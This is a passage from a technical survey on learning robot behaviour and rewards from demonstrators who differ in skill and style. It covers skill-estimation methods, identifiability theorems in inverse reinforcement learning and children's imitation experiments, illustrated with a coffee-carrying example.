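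| Swimmer, 0.05–0.15 | 34 | 49 | 195 | 244 |
| Walker, 0.05–0.15 | 605 | 1,140 | 2,962 | 3,533 |

LEOS-IL beat every baseline and came close to GAIL trained on the good data alone. The comparison with ILEED is not quite fair, because ILEED learns only from the recordings, without any practice on the task. ILEED's score also depended on which saved policy was used. In the wide-range test on the swimmer, its best policy scored 345, more than LEOS-IL's average, but its last five averaged 17. Picking the best one would require knowing the true reward.

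When skills varied widely, the skill estimates were off by less than 0.004 on average. When skills fell in a narrow range, LEOS-IL ranked people correctly but overestimated their skill by 0.03 to 0.13 on average. Before practice, only 43% to 79% of the pairs it labelled good were actually good, depending on the robot. Practice and relabelling raised this to at least 88%. But the researchers set the share of pairs to keep as good to the true average, which a developer would not normally know. Keeping 20% instead of the correct 10% cut the ant's reward from 5,932 to 1,757.

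### What LEOS-IL learns from two good routes

These artificial demonstrators fit the LEOS-IL model by design because they all drew on the same two programs. But real people can do a task well in different ways. Suppose Anna and Ben are equally skilled and provide the same amount of data. Anna passes the stool on the left and Ben on the right. Their different routes affect 30 of every 100 steps, and they act identically in the other 70.

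The classifier can identify Anna from every left-hand step and Ben from every right-hand step, but it cannot tell them apart on the steps they share. The formula can fit this by giving left-hand steps a score of 1, right-hand steps 0 and shared steps 0.5. If the fitted scores for shared steps are just above the threshold of 0.5, Anna's estimated skill is 1 and Ben's is 0.7. If they are just below it, the estimates are 0.3 and 0. Either way, the estimates for two equally skilled people differ by 0.3, which is more than enough to pass the check in step 4.

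An expert query doesn't fix this. If the expert checks a left-hand step, its label is correct, so Ben's route stays labeled as bad. If the expert checks a right-hand step, its label is wrong, so LEOS-IL reverses all the labels and Anna's route is labeled as bad instead. Checking one step of each kind would reveal the problem, because one label would be right and the other wrong, but LEOS-IL uses the answers only to decide whether to reverse every label.

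Either route delivers the coffee. But if Anna also taps the cup and her behaviour counts as good, LEOS-IL would reward the robot for tapping.

Real differences in skill may not help either. Suppose there are four carriers, one for each combination of left or right route and skilled or clumsy grip. The route shows in 30 steps out of 100, but the grip shows in only four. A step that reveals either one halves the number of carriers who could have produced it, so scoring by route provides 7.5 times as much information about who was acting as scoring by grip. LEOS-IL has only one scale to score with, so it would probably use most of that scale for the route.

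### Judging new people from labelled examples

In *Learning to Discern*, Kuhar, Cheng and colleagues (2023) argue that estimating skill without an outside label of quality is an ill-posed problem. Their method needs some recordings that people have labelled good, okay or bad. It cuts these into short segments and marks each with how far through the task it comes, because the same movement can be fine at one point and a mistake at another. One network learns to represent the segments, and a second learns to score those from better recordings above those from worse ones. To judge a new recording, the method counts how many of its segments look like those in the good group.

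The researchers tested this on 300 recordings of the square-nut task by six operators, with half of the recordings labelled. When the same six people appeared in both halves, 43 of the 50 recordings that the method picked from the unlabelled half were good. A policy trained on those 50 and the 50 best labelled recordings succeeded 66% of the time, as often as with a perfect selection. The success rate was 54% with ILEED and 44% with a random selection.

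In a harder test, the unlabelled recordings came from three people who had supplied none of the labelled ones. Of the 50 recordings the method picked, 39 were good, and the resulting policy succeeded 44% of the time, compared with 46% for a perfect selection. The compatibility score of Gandhi and colleagues, which compares actions with those of an expert policy, found 23 good recordings and led to a policy that succeeded 38% of the time.

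This is encouraging, but the labelled half contained only one operator at each level of quality. The network could therefore have learned what was distinctive about one good operator, and the test shows only that this carried over to one other good operator. Speed may be part of the explanation, since inexperienced operators took almost twice as long on this task in *The Relative Value of Demonstration Data*.

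Labels must cover good and bad examples of each style to separate skill from style. If every good example passes the stool on the right, a network can learn that going right makes a delivery good. A few recordings of competent people passing on the left, labelled as good, would provide counterexamples. Labels for whole recordings are also coarse. Kuhar and colleagues note that a poor demonstration can contain useful parts, which their method throws away.

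### Measuring people on tasks with known answers

Some errors are consistent enough to correct rather than discard. In *MIND MELD*, Schrum, Hedlund-Botti and colleagues (2022) studied people who taught a simulated car by correcting it. While the car drove itself, the teachers turned a steering wheel to show what it should have done. They all first corrected the same set of prepared drives, for which a planning program had calculated the right steering angle $o_t$ at each moment.

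A network receives the person's corrections $a$ from shortly before to shortly after time $t$, together with a personal embedding $w_p$, and estimates the right angle as

$$\hat o_t=a_t+\hat d\big(a_{t-\Delta t:t+\Delta t},\,w_p\big)$$

where $\hat d$ is the predicted difference between the right angle and the person's own. If someone always turns the wheel half as far again as necessary, a correction of 30 degrees from that person should count as 20. As in InfoGAIL, another network has to recover the embedding, which encourages it to hold information about the person. For a newcomer, the researchers fit only $w_p$, as in Maia4All, using the calibration drives.

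The system, trained on 76 people and tested on 42 others, improved the second group's calibration corrections by 37.6%. The embeddings were moderately correlated with how far people over- or under-corrected and with how early or late they reacted.

Each newcomer then taught the car to reach a large ball without hitting obstacles, using three methods in random order. With MIND MELD, the car reached the ball 2.1 times as often as with unaltered corrections of the same type, and 2.6 times as often as with behaviour cloning. The advantage over unaltered corrections varied with how early or late people tended to react.

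Calibration compares people with the right answers rather than with one another, so it can detect an error that everybody makes, such as reacting late. However, the answers can also reflect a style. If the planning program passes an obstacle on the left, someone who safely steers to the right appears to make a large error. Calibration tasks should therefore have only one acceptable answer, or the scoring should accept several. The method also assumes that people make the same errors in the new task as in the calibration tasks, which were similar to it in this study.

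### Judging by outcomes

Whether the cup arrives full is evidence of the carrier's skill, regardless of how they moved. Suppose a competent carrier succeeds on 95% of deliveries and a beginner on 70%. The chance of at least nine successes in ten deliveries is then 91% for the competent carrier and 15% for the beginner, so ten deliveries will often distinguish them, whichever side they pass on.

Many datasets lack this evidence because their makers keep only successful recordings. In *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience*, Chen, Lessing and colleagues (2025) start from such a dataset and use the robot's own successes and failures instead. They train a policy on all the demonstrations, let it try the task, and train a classifier to tell states in successful attempts from states in failed ones. They then drop the demonstrations that look most like the robot's failures and retrain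 the policy. On a simulated square-nut task, this raised average success from 79.9% to 94.4%. When a real robot had to pick up a strawberry, the method mostly dropped demonstrations that approached it from above and kept those that approached from the side. *CUPID* (2025) also uses the robot's attempts, to estimate how much each demonstration raises or lowers the robot's performance.

The robot's outcomes measure how well it can copy a strategy, not how skilled the demonstrator was. Chen, Lessing and colleagues point out that a strategy may fail because the dataset contains too few examples of it. If only one carrier in ten passes on the left, the robot may hit the stool on that side however skilled the carrier was. Dropping the left route may then be sensible if the robot only has to deliver coffee, but the robot's failures don't show that the carrier is unskilled. If the robot never tries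 the left route, its attempts provide no evidence about that route.

Each person's success rate is therefore the best starting point for separating skill from style. It doesn't depend on which side of the stool a safe carrier passes, and a harmless tap doesn't lower it. Researchers need to record failures and give everyone equally difficult tasks, since a beginner in a wide kitchen may spill less than an expert in a narrow one. Success rates don't show which part of a delivery went wrong, so quality labels on shorter segments are still useful if they cover several styles. Calibration is most useful for errors that a person repeats, because researchers can correct those errors and keep the rest of the recording.

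## When differences between people reveal the shared goal

Success rates can separate skill from style only if the observer already knows what counts as success. Otherwise the observer has to infer the goal from behaviour, and one person's behaviour always fits many goals. Watching several people can narrow these down, depending on how the people differ. In theory, the most useful demonstrators have exactly the same goal but act under different conditions.

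### One free number for every state

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out which rewards fit one person's behaviour. They assume that the person maximises discounted reward plus a bonus for acting randomly, which has weight $\lambda$. If $\pi$ is the person's policy, the rewards that explain it all have the form

$$r(s,a)=\lambda\log\pi(a\mid s)+v(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')$$

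Here $v(s)$ is the total that the person expects from state $s$ onwards. Any choice of $v$ gives a reward that reproduces the policy. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, a reward consists of $nk$ numbers, but the policy contains only $n(k-1)$ independent numbers because the probabilities in each state add up to one. This leaves one number per state free.

Choices show how good an action is in total, but not how much of that value comes from the action itself and how much from where it leads. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* traces this result to econometrics, where Magnac and Thesmar published a version in 2002. The rewards that fit these choices all predict the same behaviour in the recorded environment, but their predictions may differ once somebody moves the stool.

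### Two people with one reward

Cao and colleagues also prove that two people can be enough. If they share a reward but differ sufficiently in their discount factors, or in what their actions lead to, their policies determine the reward up to an added constant, which affects no decision. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned "sufficiently" into a condition that a computer can check. When only the discount factors differ, the condition is

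$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix}P_{a_1}-P_{a_2}\\ \vdots\\ P_{a_1}-P_{a_k}\end{pmatrix}=n-1$$

where $P_a$ is the table of transition probabilities under action $a$, and the rank is the number of independent rows.

For a small example, take two people who are each either in the hall or in the kitchen. Every minute, they either stay or walk to the other room. The condition holds, because

$$P_{\text{stay}}-P_{\text{walk}}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}-\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

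has one independent row, and $n-1=1$. Ben cares only about the current minute and Anna plans ahead. Both have $\lambda=1$.

| | Chance of walking from the hall | Chance of walking from the kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Ben ($\gamma=0$) | 27% | 27% |
| Anna ($\gamma=0.5$) | 50% | 12% |

Ben ignores the future, so his log-odds of walking equal the immediate reward for walking minus that for staying: $\ln(0.27/0.73)\approx-1$. The same difference applies to Anna, but her log-odds are 0 in the hall and −2 in the kitchen. The prospect of being in the kitchen must therefore add 1 to her log-odds of walking in and subtract 1 from her log-odds of walking out. Anna counts the future at half its value, so the kitchen is worth 2 more to her in total than the hall. By the formula for $r$, a minute spent staying in the kitchen gives $\ln(0.88/0.5)+0.5\times2\approx1.57$ more reward than one spent staying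 in the hall.

Neither person's behaviour alone would have been enough to reveal the shared goal. Ben would act the same if the kitchen gave no extra reward. Anna's choices would also fit a reward under which walking into the kitchen has no penalty and walking out has a penalty of 2.

Differences in people's surroundings can reveal the shared goal, just as differences in their patience can. Rolland and colleagues simulated two experts on a grid of 100 squares, where each move had a chance of going to a random neighbouring square instead. That chance was 20% for one expert and 40% for the other. The recovered reward matched the true one up to a constant.

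In practice, the difference between the two people must also be large enough to measure. In the example, solving for the kitchen's value means dividing by the difference between their discount factors. If the factors were 0.50 and 0.51, errors of 0.01 in the measured log-probabilities could cause an error of 1 in the kitchen's value.

### Where the theorems stop

Some parts of a reward can't be recovered from demonstrations, no matter how many people give them. For example, if a phone in the kitchen rings at random, a reward for its ringing changes nobody's choices. Rolland and colleagues prove that the full reward is never identifiable when the state includes something like this phone, which changes independently of what people do.

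The gap is often harmless, because a robot that cannot affect the phone can act well without closing it. On a grid with wind, four experts who faced different wind patterns were enough to train an optimal policy for a new pattern, although the reward was still not fully determined. But the gap would matter for a robot that could unplug the phone. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) makes the general point that even unlimited feedback in one environment may not rule out rewards that fail in another.

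Stronger assumptions about the reward make it easier to identify. In a model of a firm's investments, Rolland and colleagues could not identify the reward until they assumed that it combined three known quantities. In the coffee example, assuming that only spills and delivery time matter would settle whether the tap is part of the goal, but only by ruling it out in advance.

The theorems also assume that the discount factors are known, but recordings don't include them. Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, studied experts who share a reward but have different, unknown discount factors, like doctors who differ in how quickly they take patients off a ventilator. In a toy problem with two experts, every pair of discount factors they tried fitted the experts' behaviour exactly with some reward, and about 40% of those rewards transferred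 badly to new tasks. With three experts, only the true discount factors fitted, both in this problem and in two others. Each extra expert adds an equation for every state and action, but only one unknown for every state, plus a discount factor. However, the researchers had the experts' exact policies. With probabilities estimated from recordings, several combinations would probably fit about equally well.

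A bigger limitation is that everyone must want the same thing. Anna may like the kitchen more than Ben does. If the kitchen gives Ben no extra reward, he would walk 27% of the time from either room however patient he was, and comparing him with Anna would give the wrong answer. When people have private rewards, each new person adds $nk$ unknown numbers and only $n(k-1)$ observed ones, so adding people never provides enough data to determine the rewards. Recording each person in two suitable environments would determine that person's whole reward up to a constant. It would still not show which part is shared, since anything added to the shared part can be subtracted from every personal part.

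### Excluding rewards with imperfect demonstrators

People also fall short of their own goals. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, replace the exact model of behaviour with a limit on how bad each person is. The developer declares a bound $\epsilon_k$ for demonstrator $k$, and the method keeps every reward under which nobody exceeds their bound:

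$$\mathcal{R}=\bigcap_k\Big\{r:\ \max_\pi J_r(\pi)-J_r(\pi_k)\le\epsilon_k\Big\}$$

$J_r(\pi)$ is the average discounted reward that policy $\pi$ earns under $r$. To fix the scale, the rewards of all state-action pairs are non-negative and add up to one. Each new person can only remove rewards from this feasible set, and is certain to remove some if a large enough share of their behaviour is new and their bound is small enough. For example, if earlier demonstrators covered ten state-action pairs and the new person spends 20% of the time on others, any bound below $0.2/10=0.02$ guarantees that some rewards are removed.

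Kim and colleagues call the recovery exact when the best behaviour is optimal under every reward that remains. They give two ways to get close to this:

- Some weighted mixture of the demonstrators behaves almost optimally and has a small average bound. If the mixture's state-action frequencies differ from the best ones by 0.05 in total and its average bound is 0.02, no remaining reward makes the best behaviour look more than 0.07 short of optimal.
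- Every seriously wrong reward makes at least one demonstrator look worse than their bound allows. Nobody has to be nearly optimal, but the bounds have to be close to people's true shortfalls.

The main experiment tested the second route on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals, some of which were shortcuts. Each simulated demonstrator knew how to use only one portal. The behaviour that was best under the learned reward fell 0.389 short of optimal with one demonstrator and 0.043 short with 20. A maximum-entropy method's shortfall barely improved, from 0.564 to 0.550, because the method fitted a reward to what most demonstrators did, and very few of them knew how to use any given portal.

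In a second test, five programs could each use one of five arithmetic tools, and a small language model was trained on their examples to score answers. It scored a correct answer higher than one with at most one mistake 63.7% of the time when trained on examples from one program, and 75.2% of the time with examples from all five. The maximum-entropy method averaged 32.3%, worse than guessing.

### A bound that is too low

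All of this depends on the bounds being high enough. Let $\Delta$ be the reward for putting the cup on the counter minus the reward for putting it on the stool, and suppose its true value is 1. A carrier who uses the counter 90% of the time falls short of the best possible reward by an average of $0.1\Delta$ if the counter is better, and $0.9|\Delta|$ if the stool is better.

| Bounds the developer declares | Values of $\Delta$ that remain |
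|---|---|
| 0.1 for this carrier (correct) | −0.11 to 1 |
| 0.05 for this carrier (too low) | −0.06 to 0.5 |
| 0.1 for this carrier, and 0.1 for a second who uses the stool 90% of the time (the second is too low) | −0.11 to 0.11 |

In the second row, the set no longer contains the true reward, and the method understates how much the counter matters. In the third, the second carrier's true shortfall is 0.9, and trusting that carrier too much leaves no evidence about which place is better. Neither set is empty, so the developer gets no warning. When the bounds are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them while checking performance on held-out data. Guessing a bound is harder still because it is a fraction of a total reward spread over all states and actions, not a rate of spills.

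A reward that is equal everywhere also satisfies any set of bounds, since all behavior scores equally well under it. Kim and colleagues therefore choose the feasible reward that best separates the demonstrators from a baseline, such as a policy that acts at random. But if every carrier taps the cup out of habit and the baseline seldom does, rewarding the tap increases the separation, so the chosen reward may well favor tapping.

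### When everybody taps

If ten carriers all tap, that may be strong evidence that the task requires tapping, but only if they didn't pick it up from a shared source. If tapping were an unnecessary habit that each person had independently with a 30% chance, the probability that all ten would tap is $0.3^{10}$, about 6 in a million. But if they all copied one instructor, they count as a single person, and if tapping is the convention in their building, even a thousand more carriers from there would add no evidence.

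One full cup delivered without a tap, perhaps by a visitor from another building, would show more than all of these recordings.

### How children decide which actions matter

Psychologists have tested whether children reason this way. *Children's imitation of causal action sequences* (Buchsbaum, Gopnik and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of someone who wipes their hands before opening a jar of peanut butter. Wiping may look necessary after one demonstration, but after several an observer may notice that the person always turns the lid and only sometimes wipes their hands.

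In the experiment, an adult showed preschool children a toy that sometimes played music. The adult claimed not to know how it worked and tried five sequences of three actions, such as knocking, stretching and rolling. The researchers varied which sequences were followed by music, then recorded each child's first attempt. Later, they repeated one condition with an adult who claimed to know the toy and to be teaching the child. Each condition had 27 children.

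| What the children saw | Copied a whole successful sequence | Did only the last two actions | Did only the last action | Did something else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only one sequence worked | 20 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Three sequences worked, all with the same last two actions | 10 | 7 | 0 | 10 |
| The same five sequences as in the row above, but all worked | 8 | 0 | 8 | 11 |
| As in the second row, but with a teacher | 14 | 0 | 0 | 13 |

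The children in the second row had never seen the last two actions on their own, yet seven of them left out the first. The third row is the most useful for robot learning because those children saw the same actions as the second group and only the outcomes differed. A dataset that keeps only successful recordings discards the failures that showed the second group which actions mattered.

Buchsbaum and colleagues compared the results with a Bayesian model that lists every possible set of causes and rules out those that contradict an outcome. It assumes that there are probably few causes and that adults tend not to waste effort. After two successful sequences that share their last two actions, the model gives those two actions alone a 34% chance of being chosen, and each full sequence 28%. If the second sequence fails instead, the model gives the full first sequence a 100% chance. Its predictions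 closely matched the proportions of children who made each choice.

When a teacher gave the demonstration, no child left out only the first action. A step is more likely to matter if a teacher chooses to show it. A robot that reasons this way could be misled, because people who record demonstrations for it know they are teaching but may also show their personal habits.

Children also copy for other reasons. In *The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children*, 62% of the children copied an unnecessary action at least once, and those who copied an action rated it sillier than did those who didn't copy it. They may have been following a convention rather than wrongly believing the action was needed. *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation* mentions clinking glasses before drinking, which doesn't help anyone get a drink. A robot that only has to deliver coffee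 lacks the good reason to copy it that a person who wants to fit in has.

### The same people on several tasks

Varying the task can also show which parts of the behavior belong to it. Glazer, Navon and colleagues (2024), in *Multi Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Common Sense Reward*, assume that each task's reward is known and that all experts share a second, unknown reward for how to behave. Their experts were programs that controlled a simulated robot arm, and the shared reward was for keeping the arm's hand at a set speed or the programs' commands at a set size.

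When the method learned from one task, its reward had a correlation of only 0.18 with the true shared reward. The policy trained alongside it moved at the right speed, but a policy trained from scratch on the finished reward did not, even on the same task. Training on several target positions within one task helped only on that task. New policies reached 82% to 93% of the intended speed for new targets, but 20% to 50% on other tasks.

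A reward learned from six different tasks also worked on an unseen task. Its correlation with the true reward was 0.88, and the hand moved at 0.69, compared with 0.81 for an expert and 0.32 for a policy given only the task. The success rate stayed at 98.9%.

Glazer and colleagues call the shared part "common sense", but no task required that speed. In practice, the method recovered a habit that every expert had. This is useful here because anything the method attributes to the experts in general can be left out of the task. But the method needed to be given each task's reward in advance, which a learner usually lacks.

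Without that knowledge, a developer can still cross people with tasks. Suppose carriers from two buildings deliver both coffee and letters:

| Who taps, and when | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| One building, with coffee and letters | A convention of that building |
| Both buildings, with coffee only | Something about coffee, or a wider convention about cups |
| One building, with coffee only | A local coffee convention, or different cups |
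| Both buildings, with coffee and letters | A habit that everybody shares, or a use that applies to both tasks |

The first pattern is the easiest to interpret, provided the carriers without the tap deliver equally well. The last pattern needs a different kind of evidence.

### Changing the cup or leaving out the tap

One option is to change what the tap can achieve. If carriers tap to settle a loose lid, they have a reason to stop when given cups with screw-on lids. If they keep tapping, they are following a habit or they value the tap for its own sake. As with Anna and Ben, the comparison separates an action's own value from the value of its results. A learner may be able to arrange such changes itself. In *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026), the learner's behaviour creates different environments for the agent whose reward it is trying to infer.

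The most direct test is to ask carriers to skip the tap on randomly chosen deliveries and compare the results. If skipping it caused a spill 5% of the time, the chance of 59 deliveries in a row without a tap or a spill would be $0.95^{59}$, or just under 5%. About 60 spill-free deliveries without the tap are therefore fairly good evidence against a risk that large, but only for the cups and lids in the test.

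The developer also has to measure the right outcome. If the tap tells a colleague that the coffee has arrived, skipping the tap won't cause spills, but the coffee may go cold.
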